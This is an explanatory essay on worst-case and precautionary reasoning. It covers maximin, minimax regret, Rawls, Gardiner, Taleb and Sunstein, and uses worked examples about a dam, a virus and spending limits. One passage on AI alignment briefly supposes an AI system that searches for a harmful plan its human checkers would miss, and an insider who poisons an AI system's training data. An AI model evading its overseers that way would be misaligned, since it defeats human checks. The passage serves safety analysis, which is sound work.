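# Worst-case reasoning without likelihoods: why it cannot say when to stop or what to guard against first

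## Severity, likelihood and the two questions a precaution must answer

In worst-case reasoning, a person, company or government chooses precautions by asking what the most harmful result of a course of action could be, and then acts to prevent it. It is common where a mistake could kill many people. Diplomats have written versions of it into environmental declarations, and governments have used it to justify counterterrorism spending. Both sides also use it in the dispute over an AI pause, which is a halt or deliberate delay in training or developing the most capable AI systems.

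Some worst-case arguments include an estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. Others use severity-only reasoning, which bases the choice of precaution only on how bad the outcome would be. A small invented case is enough to show the problems with this.

### A city with three dangers

Suppose a city has $60 million to spend this year, and whatever it does not spend on protection goes to schools, roads and clinics. An old dam upstream could fail and kill 10,000 people. A chemical plant could release a toxic cloud and kill 1,000. A heat wave could kill 100. For each danger, the city can buy a $20 million measure that removes it for one year.

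The council now knows the severity of each disaster, which is the size of the harm if the disaster happens. It does not know the likelihood, which is the probability that the disaster happens in a given year. From severity alone, it cannot tell how many of the three measures to buy, if any, or which to buy first. The dam is the obvious first choice only if a dam failure is not vastly less likely than a heat wave.

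Here are two sets of likelihoods that fit the same severities:

| Disaster | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood per year (set A) | Expected deaths per year (set A) | Likelihood per year (set B) | Expected deaths per year (set B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam failure | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Chemical release | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Heat wave | 100 | 1 in 5 | 20 | 1 in 20 | 5 |

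The expected deaths are an example of an expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The right order of protection is the reverse of the order of severity under set A, but under set B the dam comes first.

The council needs a ranking rule to decide which of several dangers to guard against first. Since the three measures cost the same, it can rank the dangers by expected deaths. It needs a stopping rule to decide when further spending on protection is no longer worthwhile, and for that it also needs a way to compare deaths with dollars.

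Governments make the comparison using the value of a statistical life. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, in a Federal Register notice (2026), described this value as a person's willingness to pay for a small reduction in the risk of dying. Willingness to pay is the most that a person or a society would give up to remove or reduce a risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation currently uses that figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates every year. Its figure for 2016 was $9.9 million, so older analyses may reasonably use $10 million.

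At $14.2 million per life, the heat measure is worth $284 million a year under set A, the chemical measure $1.42 million and the dam measure $142,000. The council should buy the heat measure and stop. Under set B, with the same severities, the dam measure is worth $142 million and the heat measure $71 million, so the council should buy both and then stop.

Agencies that regulate deadly hazards disagree about pricing lives. ABC News (2026) reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency had stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules for fine particles and ozone because it found the estimates too uncertain, though its administrator said it would still consider lives saved. Regulators who count lives without pricing them can still rank measures by lives saved per dollar, but they cannot use that ranking alone to decide when to stop spending.

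Expected deaths may not capture everything that matters, because a single disaster that kills many people seems worse than the same number of deaths spread over a year. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* opens with such a case. Austria observed two days of national mourning when 155 people died in a train accident at Kaprun, while the country's roads kill several hundred people a year and nobody calls it a catastrophe. Perhaps societies should pay extra to avoid concentrated losses, but they would still need likelihoods. In the best-known definition that Stefánsson discusses, from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, one risk is more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but could kill more people at once. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Applying this definition requires probabilities, which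 Stefánsson points out is a weakness for dangers such as advanced AI, where precise probabilities do not exist.

### How much can anyone know about likelihood?

The council may reply that it would gladly use likelihoods if it had them. How good a reply this is depends on what it is missing. The literature distinguishes several conditions, and most of the examples here are Stefánsson's:

- Under risk, people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In Russian roulette with one loaded chamber out of six, the chance of death is 1 in 6.
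- Under bounded uncertainty, they know only that a probability lies within a range. Someone might judge that the chance of a climate catastrophe is at least 10% and at most 20%, and be unable to narrow it further.
- Under Knightian uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but can assign no probabilities to them. Stefánsson puts human extinction through AI here, since experts who offer a number would admit that they are guessing. (If one takes the guesses even a little seriously, the case moves into bounded uncertainty.)
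- Under ignorance, they cannot even list the outcomes. A radically new technology, or a scheme to alter the climate on purpose, might do harm of a sort that nobody has yet thought of.

Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where calculation or past statistics show how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to such a group. One of his examples of measurable risk is champagne bottles bursting. A producer loses a nearly constant share of them, so the loss becomes a fixed cost, like labour. Fire insurance also turns the risk of losing a building into a fixed cost, by pooling many owners. Knight used the distinction to explain profit. Competition should push prices down to cost, and firms can plan for measurable risk as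 part of cost, so he concluded that only unmeasurable uncertainty could explain why profits persist.

Knight also conceded that when a person faces one isolated decision, it makes no difference to their conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because they turn an opinion into odds and act on those. He thought that hardly any decision is truly isolated, except one that puts a whole fortune or a life at stake. Together, the two remarks suggest that he would not have accepted "this has never happened before" as an excuse for having no estimate of a catastrophe's likelihood.

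Also in 1921, the British economist John Maynard Keynes reached a related view, working from logic. He argued that many probabilities have no numerical value, and that people cannot always rank two of them. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and Keynes thought it reasonable to take the umbrella or leave it on a whim. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, listed the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as matters with no scientific basis for calculating any probability. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He added that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had weighted each advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added them up.

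Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. This may describe behaviour accurately, but it leaves open whether any evidence supports the implied probability.

Keynes accepted that people can often tell which of two events is likelier without measuring either likelihood. Suppose the city's engineers are sure only that the dam is likelier to fail than the chemical plant is to leak. The dam failure is also the worse disaster and the measures cost the same, so the council can put the dam first of those two dangers without needing a figure. If the worse disaster were the less likely one, knowing which was likelier would not settle which to guard against first. In either case, the council still would not know when to stop adding precautions.

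### Maximin

The best-known rule for choosing without likelihoods is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the dam example, the payoffs are in millions of dollars, with each of the 10,000 deaths valued at $14.2 million.

| | The old dam would have held | The old dam would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the measure | −20 | −20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −142,000 |

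A council that follows maximin compares the lowest number in each row. These are −20 in the top row and −142,000 in the bottom row, so it pays. It uses no probabilities, and it would still pay if the price were $20 billion.

A council that goes by expected loss also needs the probability of failure. The measure pays for itself if the yearly probability, multiplied by 142,000, is greater than 20, which means a probability above 1 in 7,100. This is the break-even probability, the lowest probability of a catastrophe at which a given precaution pays for itself. Bounded uncertainty is therefore often less of an obstacle than it seems. If engineers can say only that the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5,000, the council can still conclude that the measure pays for itself, because the whole range is above 1 in 7,100.

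Maximin has serious defenders, but they recommend it only under special conditions, mainly that reliable probabilities are missing and that the chooser gives up little by playing safe.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

In law and diplomacy, worst-case reasoning usually appears as the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before science has established the harm. Stefánsson notes that there is no real consensus on how to interpret the principle. The rules differ greatly in what they demand.

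The weak form removes an excuse for delay. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The preamble of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a binding treaty, has similar language about threats to biological diversity. This is reasonable, since hardly anyone waits for certainty before buying insurance. But the weak form settles very little about how much precaution to take. A government cannot judge whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how much harm it will prevent, which depends on how likely the harm is without the measure.

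The strong form forbids an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. The UN General Assembly came close to this in the World Charter for Nature of 1982. Where an activity is likely to pose a significant risk to nature, its proponents must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and where people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects, "the activities should not proceed". The first requirement is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with the burden of proof on the proponent. The second is much harsher, since people fully understand the effects of almost nothing new. A great deal therefore depends on how officials interpret the opening condition about significant risk, because that is where they would consider likelihood, if they consider it at all.

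### Half of the equation

The security technologist Bruce Schneier attacked this style of argument in a CNN essay, *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010). At a conference, a moderator had asked a panel of cybersecurity leaders for their nightmare scenarios, and they described attacks on communications, the power grid and the financial system. Schneier's own nightmare was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios. He described worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain, which amounts to setting its probability to one.

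Schneier's main complaint is that worst-case thinking is "only half of the cost-benefit equation". Every decision has costs and benefits, and a person who looks only at what could go wrong assesses both poorly. He also objects that worst-case thinkers assume, without argument, that whoever proposes an action must prove the nightmare impossible. They can support any position or its opposite, for example by opposing a nuclear power plant because it might melt down, or defending it because without it the power might run out and society collapse. And they give weight to what people do not know and can only imagine. He uses the phrase "possibilistic thinking" for the result, in which people speculate about what could possibly go wrong instead of asking what is likely to.

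Most of this seems right, but Schneier calls the feared outcomes "extreme but improbable" without offering estimates. That is probably fair for some of his examples, but it is a claim about likelihood and needs evidence as much as the opposite claim does. He also holds that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. The World Charter similarly places the burden on the proponent of a new activity, while Schneier wants it to fall on the proponent of a new security measure. Who bears the burden therefore depends on what counts as the change, and in a dispute over a new technology, both the technology and the restriction on it may qualify.

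People still need to imagine disasters, because someone who does not suspect that an outcome is possible cannot prepare for it, estimate its probability or look for evidence about it. A city that had never imagined the dam failing would not have sent engineers to inspect it. Severity-only reasoning goes wrong because it leaves out likelihood. The moderator's question to the panel was sensible, but somebody needed to follow it by asking how likely each attack was and what it would cost to prevent.

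## When deciding on the worst case is reasonable

Several philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists argue that it is sometimes reasonable to decide based on the worst outcome without first asking how likely it is. Their arguments are better than those of the people Schneier criticised, mainly because they limit worst-case reasoning to particular situations.

### Rawls's three conditions for maximin

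The best-known defence of maximin comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which basic rules people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it, including whether they would be rich or poor and which religion they would hold. They would have no way to estimate the odds and no chance to choose again later. Rawls argued that they should choose as if an enemy were going to assign them their place, and so pick the rules under which the worst place is least bad.

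Rawls did not recommend maximin for ordinary decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it rational only under three conditions:

- The chooser has no basis, or only a very insecure one, for estimating probabilities.
- The cautious option guarantees an outcome that the chooser can live with, so the chooser cares relatively little about gaining more than that minimum.
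- Every other option has a possible outcome that the chooser could not accept.

One of Rawls's own examples shows why he needed them. Suppose one lottery pays either nothing or $100, and another pays either one cent or $1. A person who follows maximin takes the second lottery, giving up a chance at $100 to be sure of a cent. That is foolish unless the person will die without the cent, in which case being sure of it is worth more than any prize.

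Rawls later said that the lack of probabilities plays only a minor role, and that the other two conditions are the crucial ones. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) reaches a similar view by separating two reasons for attending to worst cases. Ambiguity-aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Risk-avoidance means paying more attention to worse outcomes even when people know exactly how likely they are. The paper concludes that risk-avoidance is the better foundation, both for Rawls's theory and for the precautionary principle. On either view, worst-case reasoning depends less on ignorance than its users often suppose. But it also no longer relies on severity alone, because giving a bad outcome extra weight requires knowing roughly what weight it had to begin with.

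The condition about caring little for further gains matters a great deal for precautions because it makes their price relevant. Under plain maximin, the city council would pay any price for the dam measure. A council that follows Rawls would first consider what else the money could buy. It might care little about $20,000, but $20 million is a third of its budget.

### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

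In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to rebuild the precautionary principle. He began with a choice between two options:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | You receive $100 | Someone shoots you |
| Option B | You receive $50 | Someone slaps you on the wrist |

A person who knows nothing about the chances should take option B. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that probabilities could reverse the choice. If option A were 99.99999% likely to pay, the chance of a bullet would be 1 in 10 million. At $14.2 million per life, that risk costs $1.42, much less than the extra $50. Option A is the better choice only if the chance of a bullet is below about 1 in 284,000. Nobody could be confident that a stranger's offer was that safe, so option B is still sensible for almost anyone who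 actually faces the choice.

Gardiner proposes that people should avoid the worst case whenever Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. He calls this the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. He thinks climate change qualifies because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the large cost of stabilising emissions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he also holds that people who argue about climate precautions disagree about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable, and not about the principle.

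Gardiner and Rawls's defenders both use insurance as an everyday example. It fits two of the conditions well, since homeowners can usually afford a premium but not the loss of a house. It fits the condition about missing probabilities badly, because insurers have detailed statistics on fires and accidents, and homeowners who insure against fire do not usually think about much less likely dangers such as meteorites.

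In the climate case, the doubtful condition is that people care little about what they would give up. The economist Jonathan Aldred tries to make this condition easier to meet by arguing that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can compensate for them, so a chooser may reasonably give up even large gains to rule them out. This may be true of the end of civilisation, but people do not treat their own deaths this way, since they accept a small risk of dying when they drive to a restaurant. *There is no core to precaution*, a direct reply to Gardiner, raises a broader objection. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and denies that any single decision rule captures them.

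### The ruin argument

Rawls and Gardiner consider a single choice, whereas Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, consider what happens when people repeatedly take the same small risk of ruin. Ruin is a loss from which nobody can recover, such as the extinction of a species or a gambler's loss of all the money he has to bet.

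Suppose an activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin each time people engage in it. The chance of surviving *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of ruin at some point in those rounds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As *n* grows, this approaches 1, however small *p* is. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a risk of one in ten thousand, which works out as follows:

| Number of rounds | Chance of ruin by then |
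|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Someone who justifies taking the risk because it is tiny can use the same argument each time the risk is repeated. Taleb and colleagues conclude that a society must treat any real risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

The warning about repetition is correct, and people who judge each risk on its own often miss it. But the calculation starts from a probability per round, so the argument depends on likelihood as well as severity. If each round carries a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, an activity repeated daily reaches even odds of ruin after about 19 years, and one repeated yearly after about 6,900 years. At one in a trillion per year, it would take about fifty times the age of the universe. A government would have good reason to treat these cases differently.

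The calculation also requires the risk to stay the same from round to round. If people learned enough from each round to halve the next round's risk, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total chance of ruin would stay below 1 in 5,000 however long they continued.

Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on repetition. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. If the destruction lasts forever, the harm is infinite, and multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. This would make likelihood irrelevant, but it would also mean that a one-in-ten chance of ruin is as bad as a one-in-a-trillion chance. Hardly anyone believes that, and a person who did would have no reason to reduce the first chance to the second.

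In practice, Taleb and colleagues apply the principle much more narrowly than this mathematics implies, reserving it for irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops because the crops can spread and cross with wild plants, but they leave small amounts of nuclear energy to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because the damage from an accident is local. Critics often object that such a principle would forbid crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that people do not cross blindfolded, and that one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's.

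They also dismiss some dangers as having "practically" zero probability, on the grounds that the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. This is a reasonable way to exclude far-fetched threats, but it estimates likelihood from a long record of past events. What counts as "genuine" in their conclusion depends on such estimates.

One of the co-authors, the philosopher Rupert Read, goes further in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*. He argues that the less people know about a threat, the more urgent it is to act, because ignorance leaves more room for a devastating outcome. On this view, climate sceptics should want stronger measures, because if climate models are unreliable, the truth may be worse than the models predict. Read admits that the truth may also be better. He can still recommend action because he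 restricts the argument to cases with a relatively small upside and an open-ended downside, which is close to what Rawls requires.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces another, more modest reason to be careful with irreversible steps to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. A government that leaves a rainforest standing can still cut it down next year, after learning more about what the forest is worth, but it cannot reverse the decision once the forest is gone. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, even for people who have no special dislike of risk.

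### The worst case as a design standard

Engineers also assume the worst, often without believing that it is likely. A programmer may want to know the longest time that a sorting program could take on any list, because a guarantee for the hardest list covers all the others. Some researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, work in the same way. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris noticed that his colleagues often gave this habit one justification when they were relying on another, and he listed the reasons separately:

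- **An opponent is looking for the weakness.** Suppose ten clever people check the plans of an AI system that is trying to harm them. Even if very few of its possible plans contain a trap that they would miss, the system will search for one of those few.
- **Most of the available options are bad.** A training process might produce a badly behaved system without anyone aiming for it, simply because there are more ways to behave badly than well. In this case the proportions matter. If half of the systems that training could produce were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half.
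- **A general solution covers the easier cases.** Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They do not think that this usually happens, but a code that is secure under that assumption is also secure when nobody is listening.
- **Effort may do most good in worlds that are worse than expected.** Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as researchers make progress. The curve is steepest where success and failure are equally likely.
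- **Many unlikely things could each go wrong.** A terrorist might join the team that labels an AI system's training data and corrupt it. Shlegeris does not find that very likely, but thinks there are probably a hundred stories about as plausible.
- **People are too optimistic about their plans**, so it helps to lean the other way.

Several of these are arguments about likelihood. An opponent makes a rare flaw much more dangerous by raising the chance that someone finds it. A bug that ordinary users would trigger once in a billion attempts may be almost certain to cause trouble if an attacker can search for it. The argument about many unlikely failures is similar to the ruin argument. If a hundred independent failures each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 63%.

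The argument about where effort does the most good even requires an estimate of how likely failure is. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve as work progresses, the benefit of a little more progress is proportional to the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. That product is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when the chance of failure is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good at even odds. Researchers should therefore concentrate on scenarios worse than they expect if they think failure is unlikely, but on scenarios better than they expect if they think it is very likely, which is the opposite of assuming the worst.

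The cryptographer's reason works without a probability because the cryptographer is answering a different question from the city council's. The cryptographer assumes a constant eavesdropper to set a standard that a code must meet before it counts as secure. A company that accepts the standard still has to decide how much to spend on encryption and how much on locks or staff training. Similarly, the city's engineers might design the dam measure to withstand the largest flood they can imagine. The council would then know what it would be buying, but not whether to buy it before the heat measure, or at all.

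The difference is easy to miss in cryptography. Good codes are cheap to use once somebody has invented them, so a company can adopt the strictest standard without spending much. Where each extra degree of protection is expensive, somebody has to decide how strict a standard is worth paying for.

Shlegeris thinks that when researchers are told their scenario is far-fetched, their answer should depend on why they are assuming the worst case. A cryptographer can agree that the scenario is far-fetched and carry on, but someone who assumes the worst because they think most of the available options are bad has to defend that as a factual claim.

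### Objections and replies

One objection to Gardiner's principle is that it is trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, of course they should. Sunstein gives the example of paying $1 to avoid a danger of unknown probability, and observes that real disputes are rarely like this. Rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions would probably raise energy prices and increase poverty, and eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean losing large gains in health, safety and wealth.

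The philosopher Greg Bognar adds that the principle is redundant. When no evidence separates the outcomes, he would give each the same probability and compare expected results. In Gardiner's example, a person who did this would give the bullet a probability of one half and choose option B, as Gardiner recommends. But the probabilities depend on how someone lists the outcomes. Extinction, for example, gets a probability of one third if the list is "no harm", "some harm" and "extinction", and one tenth if the list has ten outcomes. Gardiner's defenders accuse Bognar of the "tuxedo fallacy", the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's name for treating real decisions as if they had the known odds of a casino.

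The charge of triviality seems mostly right about disputed policies, but the principle can still be useful because governments often neglect cheap and obvious precautions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease until it was often too late to prevent severe damage. It also reports that the philosopher Daniel Steel reviewed cases of supposedly excessive precaution and found that in many of them governments had imposed no regulation at all. He found that in most of the others the measures were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin.

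Economists have raised a different objection, that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires taking a plane the next day. The plane might crash, so a follower of maximin must take the dull job, however small the chance of a crash and however good the Chicago job. Such a person could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. Harsanyi thought maximin gives reasonable advice only where it leads to about the same result as weighing outcomes by their probabilities. Kenneth Arrow and Richard Musgrave made similar objections. Musgrave argued that people may well accept a lower guaranteed minimum for a chance at larger gains.

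Sunstein replies that the economists have assumed away Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody knows whether the chance of disaster is one in two or one in a billion. Harsanyi's traveller is not in that situation, because the traveller can look up how often planes crash. A person who plays safe without knowing the odds has not shown that they would refuse a one-in-a-billion risk. Sunstein accepts that the objection has force under bounded uncertainty. If regulators knew that the chance of a terrible outcome was between 0.02% and 0.05%, a strict follower of maximin would still pay any price to remove it.

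This reply seems correct, but it defends maximin only where nobody can put useful limits on the probability. It also leaves part of the economists' complaint unanswered. Even without probabilities, a follower of maximin would give up an enormous possible gain to make the worst outcome very slightly less bad, and that choice needs a different defence.

Sunstein considers a further problem the most serious, which is how often regulators face pure Knightian uncertainty. He rejects Friedman's argument from people's choices, because an observer could also calculate probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers, and this would not show that the dogs never face real uncertainty. Still, he concedes that the pure form is rare. Regulators can often use past frequencies, and when they cannot, they can often give a range, such as a chance of catastrophe from a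 pandemic that is above 2% and below 30%. He replies only that exotic cases do arise, and that people are living with some of them now.

Sunstein had been harsher in *Maximin* (2020), which called the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation but listed four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that it is worth removing even if it is very unlikely. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the precaution in both, as Harsanyi would have predicted. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", where very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones.

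### Sunstein's two tests

For the cases that remain, Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. He illustrates this with two options whose probabilities nobody knows. The first has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and the second has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. A follower of maximin takes the first. Whether that is wise depends on what the numbers stand for. The second option looks better if the difference between −5 and −6 is a small annoyance and the difference between 10 and 15 is a large improvement. The first becomes much more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death.

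Sunstein also gives a regulatory version. Compared with a ban, a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would lead regulators to ban it to avoid the $10 million loss. He suggests they might allow it instead if a loss of that size is not a big deal.

Sunstein calls this a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, and a break-even calculation shows why it can work. Allowing the technology gives the better expected result unless the bad outcome is more than about 99.5% likely. The regulators hardly need to know the probability, because nearly every possible value leads to the same decision. The same reasoning supports a precaution that sacrifices little and prevents an enormous loss, provided the probability of that loss is above a very low break-even point. When the possible gain and loss are closer in size, the decision depends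 on the probability again. The tests also require people to say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, which may be hard when comparing deaths in a pandemic with the damage from controlling it.

Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option offers far greater gains than the other, and playing safe does not cause extremely large losses. He admits that no simple rule settles the hardest cases. But he thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures against a pandemic, climate change or AI when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that this may mean taking too many precautions.

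## Why severity alone cannot say when to stop spending

The city council could only buy or decline each of its three measures. More often, a government has to decide how much to spend on protection as well as whether to spend at all, and each extra billion tends to achieve less than the one before.

### The ordinary stopping rule

Suppose a laboratory stores a virus that would cause $1,000 billion of damage if it escaped. To find the best amount to spend on protection, the government needs four quantities:

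- *x* is the amount it spends.
- *L* is the loss if the virus escapes and nobody has prepared, here $1,000 billion.
- *p* is the probability that the threat is real, which here means the chance that the virus will get out if the government spends nothing.
- *k* measures how slowly protection works. Here it is $10 billion, and every $10 billion of spending shrinks the remaining expected loss to about 37% of what it was.

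The total cost is the spending plus the expected loss that remains:

total cost = *x* + *p·L·e*^(−*x/k*)

One more dollar of protection costs a dollar and reduces the expected loss by (*pL/k*)·*e*^(−*x/k*) dollars. The government should keep spending while that reduction is more than a dollar, and stop when it has fallen to exactly a dollar. Solving for *x* gives the stopping rule:

best *x* = *k* · ln(*pL/k*)

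If *pL* is smaller than *k*, even the first dollar spent would save less than a dollar, so the formula gives a negative number and the best amount to spend is zero.

| Probability *p* | Expected loss without protection | Best spending | Expected loss that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1bn | $0 | $1bn | $1bn |
| 1% | $10bn | $0 | $10bn | $10bn |
| 10% | $100bn | $23bn | $10bn | $33bn |
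| 50% | $500bn | $39bn | $10bn | $49bn |
| 100% | $1,000bn | $46bn | $10bn | $56bn |

The severity is $1,000 billion in every row, but the best amount to spend ranges from nothing to $46 billion. Someone who knew the severity exactly and had no idea of the probability could say only that the answer lies in that range. That rules out spending $100 billion, but it doesn't settle how much to spend.

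The break-even probability for the first dollar is *k/L*, or 1%. It rises with spending because later dollars achieve less. After $23 billion, the next dollar pays for itself only if *p* is above 10%, and after $39 billion only if *p* is above 50%. Anyone who argues for a $39 billion programme on these figures is therefore committed to a probability of at least 50%, even if they don't state one.

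The government does not need to know *p* precisely, because the total cost rises in proportion to *p* and so only the average of its estimates matters. If it thinks 1% and 50% equally plausible, it should act as if *p* were 25.5% and spend about $32 billion. If it knows only that *p* is between 10% and 50%, the best spending is between $23 billion and $39 billion.

Within that range, there is a reasonable case for spending toward the high end. A government that spends $39 billion when the true probability is 10% wastes about $8 billion, while one that spends $23 billion when the true probability is 50% ends up about $24 billion worse off than it could have been. Overspending costs less than underspending here, but this argument relies on the range of probabilities.

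Real protection rarely follows such a smooth curve. Some measures do nothing until they are complete, and others become more effective in combination. A different curve would change the numbers and the formula, but the government would still have to compare the next dollar with the expected loss it prevents. (The economist Charles Jones uses a formula of this general kind for spending to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.)

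### Maximin gives three different answers

A follower of maximin wants to choose *x* without using *p*. What they should do turns out to depend on how the protection works.

The government could pay for better seals, more inspections and more staff training, which would make an escape less likely but not impossible. If it spends *x*, the worst outcome is still that the virus escapes, for a total cost of *x* + *L*, where *L* is the loss from the escape. That total is smallest when *x* is zero, so a government that follows maximin spends nothing, even if the probability of an escape, *p*, is 50% and $39 billion could reduce it to 1%.

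This result is odd for a rule that people associate with caution. It follows because maximin compares only the worst outcomes, and spending on inspection makes the worst outcome slightly more expensive. Rawls would not have recommended maximin here, because he required the cautious option to guarantee a tolerable outcome, and no amount of inspection does.

Suppose instead that the government could remove the threat by paying the laboratory a fixed price to destroy the only stock of the virus. The most it could lose is then the price if it pays and $1,000 billion if it does not. A government that follows maximin would pay any price up to $1,000 billion. A government that minimizes expected loss would pay at most *pL*, the probability of the loss times its size, which is $100 billion if *p* is 10% and $1 million if *p* is one in a million.

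**Spending that shrinks the damage.** The government might also stockpile vaccines, which leave the chance of an escape unchanged but limit the harm. The worst outcome now costs *x* + *L·e*^(−*x/k*), which is lowest at *x* = *k* · ln(*L/k*), or about $46 billion. Maximin does give a stopping point here, but this doesn't show that severity alone can be enough, because the amount is the one in the bottom row of the table above, for a virus that is certain to escape. Schneier's complaint that worst-case thinkers treat the feared outcome as certain is exactly true in this case.

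A government that decides by expected loss would spend the same on seals as on vaccines if both reduced the expected loss equally fast. A government that follows maximin would spend nothing on seals and $46 billion on vaccines. People may have good reasons to prefer one kind of protection to the other (vaccines also help against viruses from elsewhere, for example), but maximin does not account for such reasons.

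### Minimax regret

Some decision theorists who find maximin too pessimistic prefer minimax regret, a rule usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have. The rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Like maximin, it uses no probabilities, but it counts wasted spending as a harm.

Minimax regret is attractive where experts cannot agree on weights for competing theories, because it can compare policies across the theories without any weights. Climate models, for example, differ in structure as well as in their inputs. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) point out in *Addressing partial identification in climate modeling and policy analysis* that researchers have mostly handled these differences with simple or weighted averages.

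In the vaccine example, if the virus never escapes, the best choice was to spend nothing, so the regret is *x*. If it does escape, the best choice was to spend $46 billion and suffer $10 billion of damage, a total loss of $56 billion, and the regret is whatever the government loses above that.

| Spending on vaccines | Regret if the virus never escapes | Regret if it escapes |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $944bn |
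| $10bn | $10bn | $322bn |
| $28.8bn | $28.8bn | $28.8bn |
| $46.1bn | $46.1bn | $0 |

The largest regret is smallest when spending is about $28.8 billion, where the two columns are equal. This seems a sensible compromise between doing nothing and preparing for a certain disaster. The ordinary stopping rule gives the same amount when *p* is 17.8%, so a government that follows minimax regret behaves as if it had estimated that probability.

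The 17.8% comes entirely from the price of protection and the size of the loss, and nothing about the laboratory supports it. If vaccines worked five times more slowly, so that *k* was $50 billion, the same calculation would imply a probability of 25%, even though the price of vaccines is no evidence about whether a virus will escape.

A bigger problem is that the recommended spending rises when somebody imagines a worse disaster. Suppose an adviser suggests that the virus might mutate and cause $10,000 billion of damage, ten times the original loss, and that vaccines would reduce this damage at the same rate. The government adds this possibility to its list and repeats the calculation. The best choice for the new disaster would have cost about $79 billion in total, and the spending that minimises the largest regret rises from $28.8 billion to about $48.4 billion. If a second adviser suggests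 a loss ten times larger again, that spending rises to about $69 billion.

Under worst-case reasoning, the advisers do not have to show that their disasters are plausible, because a mutation with a one-in-a-million chance changes the answer as much as one with a 10% chance. Under the ordinary stopping rule, with *p* at 10%, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10,000 billion would add $10 million to the expected loss and about $1 million to the best amount to spend.

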